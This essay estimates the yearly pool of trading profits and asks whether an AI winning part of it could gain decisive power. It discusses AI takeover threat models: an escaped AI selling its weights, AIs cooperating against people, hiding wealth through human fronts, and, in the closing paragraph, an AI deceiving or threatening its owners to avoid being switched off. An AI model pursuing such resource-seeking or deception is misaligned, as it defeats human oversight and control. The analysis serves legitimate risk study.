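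Several AIs learning together did worse. When five of them shared the same 10%, they lost about 1.8% per period, while five ideal traders would have gained 1.2%. Each AI's experimental orders moved the price, which made it harder for the others to tell what worked. An AI that trained against four ideal traders did about 2.8% better when it later traded against four AIs. These were small neural networks built for one task, so their mistakes are weak evidence about a highly capable general AI. The limits on the ideal trader are better evidence, because no amount of intelligence would remove them.

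Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, used mathematics instead of simulations to compare AI and human traders. In their model, each human has a private clue about an asset's value, while the AIs see only market prices and learn from their own profits. They reached three main results:

- The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AIs, because they can use both their clues and the price.
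- The least sophisticated humans, who ignore what prices reveal, can still beat the AIs. They lose only when there is little noise trading and their private clues are neither very good nor very bad.
- As more AIs trade, they converge on the same strategy, and the profit of each falls towards zero.

The first two results depend on the assumption that AIs have no information of their own. A model that could read every company filing and study satellite images would have private information too, perhaps better than any human's. The third result is harder to avoid, since competitors with similar models would probably find many of the same trades, though it is less of a problem for a single AI far ahead of all others.

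Results from real funds would be more convincing than games or models. Situational Awareness's returns aren't evidence of how well AIs trade, because the fund bet on AI companies rather than letting an AI choose the bets. Elm Wealth had the impression that AIs were "not doing great" in other recent financial tests, including stock picking.

### A range for the enlarged pool

If forecasts and results both follow normal curves, a forecaster who is right 53% of the time about whether a share will beat the index captures about 10% of the paper gain. An accuracy of 56% captures 20%, and 63% captures 40%. Reaching 63% would mean predicting a share's performance over a whole year about as well as Elm Wealth's experts predicted markets when they had the next day's newspaper.

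| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper gain in shares | $12 trillion | $15 trillion | $18 trillion |
| Part the forecasts capture | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Stake in each favored company | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Part left after price impact | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| **Gain from shares** | **$36 billion** | **$150 billion** | **$480 billion** |
| Short sales and other markets | $36 billion | $150 billion | $480 billion |
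| Today's pool, after some losers leave | $270 billion | $410 billion | $545 billion |
| **Enlarged pool** | **$340 billion** | **$710 billion** | **$1,500 billion** |

Better forecasts could leave the pool anywhere from well below today's $545 billion to almost three times that amount. The high estimate may be too high, because some of today's winnings come from the same share forecasts and are therefore counted twice. Reaching it would also require holding about $15 trillion of shares, more than three times the hedge fund industry's total capital.

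Only the value of the world's shares and the past spread of their returns are measured directly. The size of today's pool is estimated from reported gains, and the 60% and 50% left after price impact are rounded from Gufler and colleagues' simulation. Everything else is an assumption, including the 33%, the size of the stakes, the gains from other markets and the number of losers who leave.

Accuracy is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody can measure the forecasts of an agent that doesn't exist yet. Raising the share of the paper gain captured in the middle case from 20% to 40% would increase the pool from $710 billion to about $1 trillion.

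## Comparing the pool with world wealth, output and government budgets

The central estimate of the pool, $545 billion a year, is about 0.1% of the world's household wealth and 57% of annual US military spending. The military comparison is between two annual amounts, but household wealth is built up over lifetimes, so comparing the pool with it means little without an assumption about how many years an agent would keep winning.

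### The yardsticks

Household wealth is what people own, including homes and shares, minus their debts. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers adults in 56 markets, whose wealth at the end of 2025 totaled $517.7 trillion across four wealth bands. UBS estimates that these markets hold over 92% of the world's wealth, so the world total is at most $517.7 trillion ÷ 0.92, or about $563 trillion. The calculations below use $560 trillion.

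World GDP, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). That April edition projected $126.3 trillion for 2026. The IMF's October forecast is more than $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The 2025 figure is the right match for a pool measured in 2025. Using the October forecast instead would lower the pool's share of world GDP only from 0.46% to 0.43%.

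The IMF also publishes a much larger figure for world output in 2025, $210.3 trillion, which adjusts for the lower cost of things like haircuts and meals in poorer countries. As a percentage of output, the pool would be about half as large using this figure. But an agent buying chips or shares has to pay market prices, so the unadjusted figure is the better comparison.

World military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks it. The United States spent $954 billion of this (Arab News, *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze*, 2026), and the 29 European members of NATO spent $559 billion (European Pravda, *SIPRI*, 2026).

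The same report's military spending figures allow a rough estimate of total public spending in Germany and Spain. Germany's military spending of $114 billion was 2.3% of its GDP, which implies a GDP of about $5 trillion. German public authorities at all levels spend roughly half of that, or about $2.5 trillion. Spain's military spending of $40.2 billion was just over 2% of its GDP, which implies a GDP of a little under $2 trillion. Spanish public spending is about 45% of that, or roughly $0.9 trillion. The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in its 2025 financial year.

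The last two columns show the middle and high estimates of how large the pool might become with better forecasts.

| Yardstick | Size | Central pool, $545 billion | Enlarged pool, $710 billion | High estimate, $1,500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stocks, at the end of 2025** | | | | |
| World household wealth | $560 trillion | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Listed shares | $152 trillion | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0.99% |
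| **Yearly flows, 2025** | | | | |
| World GDP | $118 trillion | 0.46% | 0.60% | 1.3% |
| US federal spending | $7.0 trillion | 7.8% | 10% | 21% |
| World military spending | $2.9 trillion | 19% | 25% | 52% |
| German public spending | $2.5 trillion | 22% | 28% | 60% |
| US military spending | $954 billion | 57% | 74% | 157% |
| Spanish public spending | $900 billion | 61% | 79% | 167% |
| Military spending of NATO's European members | $559 billion | 97% | 127% | 268% |

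The low estimate for the enlarged pool, $340 billion, would make every percentage smaller than in the central column. SIFMA puts the value of listed shares higher, at $157.8 trillion, but using that figure would barely change the percentage in the listed-shares row.

### Which yardstick to use

Trading profits can accumulate over many years, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that trading could never matter because the yearly pool is only 0.1% of world wealth. The opposite mistake is to compare the sum of ten years of winnings with one year's GDP, which makes the agent look several times more important than it would be.

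A yearly budget is the right comparison for asking whether an agent could outspend a government, but the agent could spend only what remained after its own costs. Today's winners keep about $270 billion of the central pool after pay and other costs. That is 28% of US military spending, compared with 57% before those costs. Military budgets can also grow quickly. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* that spending outside the United States rose by 9.2% after inflation in 2025. That is an increase of about $160 billion.

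World GDP is useful for estimating how much of the world's labor and goods an agent could buy each year. The value of listed shares matters if the agent wants to own companies. Household wealth is the broadest measure, and the one to use for estimating how much of the world an agent could end up owning. It already includes most listed shares, because people own them directly or through pension funds, so adding the two would count those shares twice.

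Changes in wealth are yearly flows, like the pool, so the two can be compared directly. UBS estimates that household wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025, or about $50 trillion in its 56 markets. The central pool was about 1% of that. Some of the growth came from a weaker dollar, which raised the dollar value of European homes and savings. The World Federation of Exchanges put the rise in the value of listed shares alone at more than $23 trillion, about 42 times the pool. In a year like that, index fund owners together gain far more than all the winning traders.

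### Ten years of winnings

To compare an agent's savings with world wealth, suppose it wins the same amount every year, pays its costs, and invests what remains in ordinary assets such as index funds. Its savings after n years are:

savings = P × s × (1 − c) × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] ÷ r

Here P is the yearly pool, s is the agent's share of it, c is the part that goes to costs and taxes, and r is the yearly return on savings. The formula assumes that each year's winnings arrive at the end of the year.

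If an agent wins half of a $500 billion pool each year for ten years, has no costs and earns 5% a year on its savings, it adds $250 billion a year. The first year's $250 billion grows for nine years to $388 billion, while the tenth year's has no time to grow. The part of the formula that contains r comes to 12.58, so the total is $250 billion × 12.58, or about $3.1 trillion. Of this, $2.5 trillion is winnings and the rest is the return on them.

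Using the agent's trading returns for r would be wrong. The agent's share of the pool already includes everything it wins by trading, and once it is winning that much, more capital would not increase its winnings. The Medallion fund faces the same limit on a smaller scale.

World wealth will also grow during those ten years. The IMF projected in April that world output would rise from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, or 5.0% a year before adjusting for inflation. If wealth grows at the same rate, $560 trillion becomes about $912 trillion after ten years, which is the figure used in the last column.

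| Yearly pool | Agent's share | Costs and taxes | Savings after ten years | Share of today's wealth | Share of wealth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 50% | 0% | $3.1 trillion | 0.56% | 0.34% |
| $500 billion | 50% | 50% | $1.6 trillion | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| $545 billion | 10% | 20% | $0.5 trillion | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| $545 billion | 100% | 20% | $5.5 trillion | 0.98% | 0.60% |
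| $710 billion | 50% | 20% | $3.6 trillion | 0.64% | 0.39% |
| $1,500 billion | 50% | 20% | $7.5 trillion | 1.3% | 0.83% |
| $1,500 billion | 100% | 0% | $18.9 trillion | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Today's winners bear costs of roughly 50%. The 20% figure is a guess at what an AI's costs might be if it replaced most of the staff with computers. It would be too low if the AI's owner also had to pay ordinary company taxes.

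Even if one agent took every dollar of the highest estimate and paid nothing for its computers, as in the last row, it would end with about 2% of the world's wealth. For an individual owner, though, the sums would be enormous. UBS counts only 19 people with more than $100 billion, and an agent that won $250 billion a year would pass that mark in about five months.

The return on savings matters less than one might expect, because most of the money arrives late in the ten years and has little time to compound. The first agent in the table ends with $2.5 trillion at a 0% return and $4.0 trillion at 10%.

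More time doesn't help the agent much either if the world is also getting richer. Suppose the pool, world wealth and the agent's past winnings all grow by 5% a year. An agent that won half of a pool starting at $500 billion would add about 0.04 percentage points to its share of world wealth each year, and would need about 235 years to own a tenth of the total. An agent that took all of a pool starting at $1.5 trillion would need about 39 years. If the pool stayed at $500 billion while wealth grew, an agent that won half of it each year would never own more than 0.9% of world wealth.

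The formula assumes a steady yearly pool, so it leaves out the possibility that an agent might earn more at the start by profiting from pricing errors that had built up over many years. A one-time extra gain of $2 trillion in the first year would grow to $3.1 trillion by the end of the tenth, doubling the result in the first row. Such a gain looks unlikely, because the agent would have to trade enormous amounts without moving prices much.

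### What share one agent could take

No firm has come close to earning half of the pool. Jane Street's excess gain in 2025 was probably about $31 billion, or 6% of the central pool. The hedge fund firms TCI and Citadel each had excess gains of less than $5 billion after fees, under 1% of the pool.

Single firms take much larger shares of narrow businesses. Jane Street made 35% of the revenue of all nonbank trading firms in 2025, and the three largest firms together made 56%. Six firms won 82% of the races to trade first on the London Stock Exchange, and three crypto traders took about three quarters of the money made from Ethereum arbitrage. A few firms dominate these businesses because every firm is after the same trades, and each trade goes to the fastest firm or the one offering the best price.

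Hedge funds are far less concentrated. LCH's top 20 managers together made 21% of the industry's reported gains in 2025, little more than their share of its capital. Two managers can both do well by betting on different things. An AI could run many copies of itself on different markets and so avoid the limits of a single team of analysts, but its orders would still move prices.

Banks and commodity houses are harder to displace because much of their business doesn't depend on forecasts. In 2024, nonbank firms earned only 16% of the combined market-making revenue of banks and nonbank firms.

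These facts suggest two cases. In the cautious case, a single agent does as well as today's leaders. It matches Jane Street's share among trading firms and the combined share of the top 20 hedge fund managers, and it takes as much from banks as nonbank firms have. The other case assumes a dominance that nobody has achieved outside a few narrow businesses.

| Part of the central pool | Size | Matching today's leaders | Dominant agent |
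|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds and other investment managers | $310 billion | 21% | 50% |
| Nonbank trading firms | $95 billion | 35% | 80% |
| Banks | $110 billion | 16% | 35% |
| Commodity houses | $35 billion | 10% | 20% |
| **Agent's yearly winnings** | | **$119 billion** | **$277 billion** |
| **Share of the central pool** | | **22%** | **51%** |

The commodity percentages are guesses, and so is everything in the last column except the 80%. That figure comes from the London races, where it took six firms to reach it.

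A fifth of the pool is an ambitious but defensible assumption for one very capable agent, and half is near the upper end. If the agent won a fifth and had costs of 20%, it would make slightly less than $90 billion a year after costs and end the decade with about $1.1 trillion, or 0.12% of the world's wealth at that time. Before costs, it would win less each year than the $160 billion increase in military spending outside the United States in 2025.

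Even a fifth may be too high. Large investors usually spread their orders among several dealers so that no single dealer can exploit them. Regulators can also shut out a firm that wins too much in one market, as India's regulator temporarily did with Jane Street. And if the agent's developer sold similar models to rival firms, competition would return some of the winnings to the people on the other side of its trades.

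On the other hand, a leading firm's revenue can grow quickly. Jane Street's nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. But its rivals were growing too, so it doesn't seem to have grown mainly by taking their business, and growth across the whole industry is weak evidence that one firm could take over the rest.

### Earning 2% a day

In an online discussion about advanced AI, one commenter suggested that such an AI could make 2% a day by combining many sources of information and anticipating what other traders would do. With 250 trading days a year, an initial $1 million would grow by a factor of 1.02²⁵⁰ ≈ 141 each year.

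| After | Capital | Profit on the last day | Compared with a pool of $2 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $141 million | $2.8 million | 0.14% |
| Two years | $20 billion | $391 million | 20% |
| Three years | $2.8 trillion | $55 billion | 28 times as large |
| Four years | $398 trillion | $7.8 trillion | 3,900 times as large |

The $2 billion is a $500 billion pool divided by 250 trading days. In the first year, the AI would win about $140 million, 0.03% of the pool and too little for most other traders to notice. In the second year it would win nearly $20 billion, half of what Jane Street made in 2025. In the third year it would have to win $2.8 trillion, which is more than five times the pool and almost twice the high estimate for an enlarged pool. By the end of the fourth year, its holdings would be worth more than twice as much as all the world's listed shares.

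The agent can earn 2% a day only until its capital reaches 50 times the most it can take from the pool in a day. If it could take the whole $2 billion, it would reach that limit at $100 billion, on trading day 582, about four months into the third year. From then on it would add $2 billion a day however much capital it had. The table ignores any return on idle savings.

| Most the agent can win | Per day | Capital when the limit applies | Trading day | Capital after three years |
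|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $500 billion | $0.2 billion | $10 billion | 466 | $67 billion |
| 50% of $500 billion | $1 billion | $50 billion | 547 | $250 billion |
| All of $500 billion | $2 billion | $100 billion | 582 | $440 billion |
| All of $1,500 billion | $6 billion | $300 billion | 637 | $980 billion |

Tripling the pool allows only 55 more days of growth at 2% a day. Starting with $1 billion instead of $1 million would let the agent reach the limit about 349 trading days sooner, but it wouldn't raise the limit. The amount the agent can save over ten years therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the pool and the agent's share of it, and little on its starting money or whether it can earn 2% a day or 1%.

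In practice, the returns would fade gradually instead of stopping on one day, because each opportunity has a limited size. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $10, and the AI works out that they will be worth $20 once the results of a clinical trial come out. Owners will sell it 5 million shares as the price climbs steadily from $10 to $20. The AI pays an average of $15 a share, or $75 million, and makes $25 million. That is a 33% return on a $75 million account but only 0.03% on a $75 billion account, which would need about 60 such opportunities every day to earn 2% a day.

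Others in the same discussion objected that an AI could do that, since it can run more copies of itself while a hedge fund can't easily double its staff. This is fair for small and medium accounts, and it is one reason to think that better forecasts could enlarge the pool. But only so many companies have mispriced shares on a given day, and the copies would soon compete with each other to trade them.

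Real traders' results suggest that 2% a day is very hard to reach even with modest capital. Medallion's average return of 66.1% a year before fees works out at about 0.2% a day. Jane Street made $39.6 billion in 2025 with trading capital of about $53 billion, but earning 2% of that capital each day would have made it $265 billion.

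## Whether trading wealth on this scale would give an AI decisive power

An AI that won a fifth of the pool would clear slightly less than $90 billion a year and own about 0.12% of the world's wealth after ten years. The argument that this kind of money could make an AI dangerous has three premises:

1. An AI that predicts better than everyone else can make very large trading profits.
2. It can turn those profits into resources, such as computers, workers, property and political influence.
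3. With enough resources it would have decisive power, meaning that it could get its way even if everyone else resisted.

The first premise is true only up to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The other two are about what money can achieve, and people who worry about AI disagree on both.

### Who relies on the trading step

Writers on AI risk usually mention trading as one item in a list. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that one could imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets" and out-inventing human researchers. *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay on machine intelligence, says that "A superintelligence may want to get rich quickly". It gives the example of Renaissance's founder, Jim Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007, or about half a percent of the 2025 pool.

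Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, gives trading a bigger role. He argues that AIs with merely human abilities could defeat humanity if enough of them cooperated. They would first need "a relatively modest amount of property" that people couldn't shut down. He thinks they could then make money through quantitative finance while recruiting human allies and developing weapons. He admits it's hard to say how quickly they could make money in markets.

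Some doubts concern the forecasting itself. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) points out that the usual story of a sudden superintelligence requires an AI to rapidly improve its own predictions by modifying itself. He uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that this can only go so far, because rewriting its own code would not give an AI data that it lacks. This argues against a sudden leap, but an AI could still become a much better trader if its developers kept giving it more data and computers.

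Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but they accept that trading has limits. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, they note that trading on a piece of knowledge uses up its value to traders. They also note that how hard a market is to beat depends on the trader's ability. A much better forecaster would see errors that nobody else sees.

In John Wentworth's short story *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World*, an AI called Pinky tells its maker that the stock market is "not that inefficient" and that they have little money to start with. It plans to sell its work instead of trading, and expects to take over software, advertising, call centers and most of the media within a few years. That would bring in a few trillion dollars, but taking over the world would still take at least 15 years, because factories and experiments are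 slow and people resist. Wentworth doesn't believe that thinking is this small a part of the problem, but he wrote the story to explore a world where it is. The claim that an AI could earn 2% a day came from a reader who thought the story underrated the stock market as a source of money.

### The employee who knows the strategies

The most careful treatment of an AI's starting wealth is *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Xu and Shulman begin by questioning a story in which a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion on training an AI called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. In the story, the escaped copy outgrows Alpha and takes over the world because it doesn't have to spend resources on keeping an AI under control. But Alpha starts with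 between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the copy.

They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even with twice the fund's growth rate, they write, the employee would need 13 years to catch up. The time follows from a short formula:

years = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(employee's growth factor ÷ fund's growth factor)

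This gives 13 years only if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year. A commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that twice the growth rate could equally mean 10% a year against 5%, and calculated that catching up would then take 189 years. The exact answer is 198 years, because the employee's money grows slightly less than 5% a year relative to the fund's.

| Employee's yearly growth | Fund's yearly growth | Years to catch up |
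|---|---|---|
| 110% | 5% | 13 |
| 66% | 5% | 20 |
| 20% | 5% | 69 |
| 10% | 5% | 198 |

The first row is impossible for someone who only trades, because in the thirteenth year the employee would have to win about $810 billion, roughly one and a half times the whole pool of trading profits in 2025. The second row uses the Medallion fund's average return before fees, which Medallion earned only by staying small.

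Hoagy added that money can change hands much faster than it grows, as when investors moved trillions of dollars to BlackRock. An AI with a good record could attract clients in the same way. But managing more money would not enlarge the pool of trading profits, and the clients could take their money back.

Xu and Shulman use the analogy to argue that cash is the wrong thing to count. An employee who knows the fund's strategies carries away something like 10% of its value, because another fund would pay for them. In the same way, Alice's main asset is its own weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model can do. They estimate what the weights would be worth to Beta, a rival of Alpha, from three assumptions:

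- A monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the $1 trillion it cost to train.
- Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits.
- Beta captures 10% to 50% of the market.

The weights are worth $1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion at the low end and $3 trillion × ½ × 50% = $750 billion at the high end. The published upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving. Even with the halving, these figures may be too high. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost, and Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this works out in practice.

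Even $50 billion is more than Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025. But collecting it would be difficult, because Beta would be buying stolen software from a seller it had good reason to distrust. The sale would also create a competitor for the same trades.

The essay also quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that gives reason to think large trading profits are less likely. If some sum of money could train an AI able to take over the world, half that sum could probably have trained a slightly weaker but very profitable one six months earlier. By the same reasoning, slightly weaker AIs would already be trading before the first AI able to dominate markets was built, and they would have taken the easiest profits. The argument fails if progress comes in a sudden jump, or if one developer is far ahead and keeps its models to itself.

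### How far $90 billion a year goes

Donald Hobson, in a comment on the same essay, rejected measuring power by resources, because a weaker party can sabotage a company, steal its money or trick its staff. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, citing Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered far larger populations with small forces. Cortés and Pizarro also had many local allies, and smallpox had weakened their opponents. On this view, an AI needs only enough money to get started. Trading could easily supply that, since $1 billion a year is less than 0.2% of the pool.

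An agent that won a fifth of the pool would clear roughly $90 billion, which would easily pay for some useful things but fall far short of the price of others. The table compares that sum with some yearly costs.

| Purchase | Cost for a year | Share of $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 advanced AI chips, rented at $3 an hour each | $2.6 billion | 3% |
| 10,000 specialists at $300,000 each | $3 billion | 3% |
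| As much lobbying as everyone does in Washington | $4.4 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic's computing contracts | $108 billion | 120% |
| The US military | $954 billion | 1,060% |

The chip rent and the salaries are assumptions, and the lobbying figure is a rough one for 2024. The fourth row comes from the purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's filings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), these total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. So the agent could afford a large staff and a lot of lobbying, but it couldn't match what one AI company has already agreed to spend on computing.

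Computers could be worth much more to an AI than to a human owner, because an AI can use them to run copies of itself. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. If that computing power cost $1 trillion, as in the story about Alice, and ran 300 million copies, each copy would cost about $3,300 a year. At that price, the agent's $90 billion would pay for 27 million human-level workers for a year.

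That would be a huge workforce, but others could hire at the same price. The US military budget would pay for about 286 million workers. Cheap AI labor lets everyone hire more, so the agent would be as outnumbered as before unless other people's AIs refused to work against it. Kokotajlo expects them to refuse, since the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might quietly undermine the company. Karnofsky's scenario also assumes that AIs cooperate with one another against people. If they did, it would matter little who had more money.

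Existing fortunes are some evidence that money alone doesn't bring decisive power. Some of the 19 people with more than $100 billion have great influence, but none can overrule the government of a large country. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic hopes to list its shares at $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both valuations exceed the $1.1 trillion the agent would save in ten years, although a company can't spend its valuation as cash.

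An AI might use the same money differently from a rich person. Most rich people have little reason to overturn a society that protects their property. Those who wanted to would have to hire people who have their own aims and might go to the police. An AI could hire copies of itself instead, if it could trust them. Pinky can't trust its copies, because each would learn different things and understand the world differently. An AI could also save nearly everything it earned, and might have less to fear from the law than a person does.

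The biggest difference may be in knowing what to buy. Wentworth's essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. He was one of the richest people in the world, but his wealth could not buy a vaccine that nobody had invented. An AI that was far better at research might know how to turn a few billion dollars into a technology that no billionaire today could buy.

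If an AI could design a weapon that nobody could counter, a few million dollars might be enough. Its power would come from that ability, and the size of the trading pool would hardly matter. If it had to compete with governments by buying the same things they buy, $90 billion a year would be too little. Large trading profits could be decisive only for a plan that costs too much for an ordinary startup but is cheap enough that governments and big companies couldn't easily outspend it.

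### Trading compared with selling AI work

AI companies already earn more by selling their models' work than any trading firm earned in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion.

| | Yearly revenue or winnings | Left after costs |
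|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its October 2026 pace | $81 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter |
| OpenAI, at its November 2026 pace | $50 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter |
| Jane Street, 2025 | $39.6 billion | About two thirds, judging by its published quarters |
| Agent with a fifth of the pool | $109 billion | $87 billion, if costs are 20% |

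Anthropic and OpenAI together are selling at a pace of $131 billion a year, which is 24% of the central pool. The sum is rough because the companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes what its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The yearly figure also holds only if sales continue at their recent pace. OpenAI's pace did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

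Trading is much more profitable than running an AI company for now. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue. An agent that wanted cash to spend on something else would do better by trading. But if it wanted computers to run on, an AI company would suit it well despite the losses, because customers and investors are paying for those computers.

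An AI could also earn far more by selling work than by trading. Workers' pay is roughly half of world GDP, or about $60 trillion a year. An AI that did a tenth of that work for a tenth of the price would take in $600 billion, slightly more than the central estimate of the trading pool. Its customers would gain, so they would have no reason to leave, whereas a trader who wins too much drives its counterparties away. Competition between AI companies could push prices below a tenth, but it would reduce trading profits too.

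The companies with the best models have mostly chosen to sell them rather than trade with them. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, once had more than 20 researchers and engineers working on a trading project. One former employee has said that its AI sometimes beat the market in simulations. The lab's leader had other priorities, though, and the project faded away. This is weak evidence about what today's much more capable models could earn.

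An AI that sold its work would also gain influence that trading profits don't bring. In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, people create enormous numbers of AIs because it is profitable and give them roles in companies, factories and armies, where the AIs would hardly need to buy influence.

### Who could freeze the money

Trading profits are entries in the records of brokers, banks and clearing houses, which make sure both sides of a trade pay. An AI can't legally own an account, so it would need to steal somebody's identity or work through a person or company. Either way, its wealth would depend on institutions that can refuse to pay out.

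Exchanges and governments sometimes refuse to let owners keep or use their wealth. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning of nickel trades after the price had more than doubled in a few hours. Two financial firms, Elliott and Jane Street, sued for about $470 million in lost profits, and an English court ruled against them. In the same year, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. An AI with no army could also lose its savings, since even a state with nuclear weapons lost access to that much money.

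Before authorities could seize an AI's trading profits, they would have to notice them and find a legal reason to take them. India's regulator did not ban Jane Street until July 2025, over trades going back to January 2023, and the deposit it demanded was about 13% of what the firm had made in India. An AI that avoided manipulation and spread its trades across many firms might go unnoticed for years, at least while its profits were small. It could also spend the money as it came in, although police can also seize what it buys, such as a data center.

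Cryptocurrency offers a partial way around this, because whoever knows the secret key controls the coins. But the markets that run entirely on blockchains are small, judging by the modest profits of Ethereum's arbitrage traders. Most sellers of chips, land and electricity also want ordinary money, and exchanging large amounts of cryptocurrency for it means dealing with firms that check customers' identities.

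Regulators have begun to think about AI traders, though mainly as a danger to markets. In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Hall asked whether neural networks could come to choose and carry out trading strategies themselves, and how this might affect financial stability.

Courts and regulators would be much less of a threat to an AI with a lawful owner. Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent servers and buy property for an AI in their own names, so that the authorities see nothing unusual. A company can also own an AI's earnings openly, as AI developers do now. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), once the company's shares are listed, a firm owned by its seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust will be able to choose a majority of the board. The billions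 that customers pay for the work of Anthropic's models belong to the company, and no court would freeze that money just because an AI did the work.

If a hedge fund's AI won a fifth of the pool, the fund's owners could legally spend the money on computers or politics, and they could also switch the AI off. The AI itself would gain power from the money only if it could influence the owners, by deceiving them, threatening them, or giving advice so profitable that they stopped questioning it.
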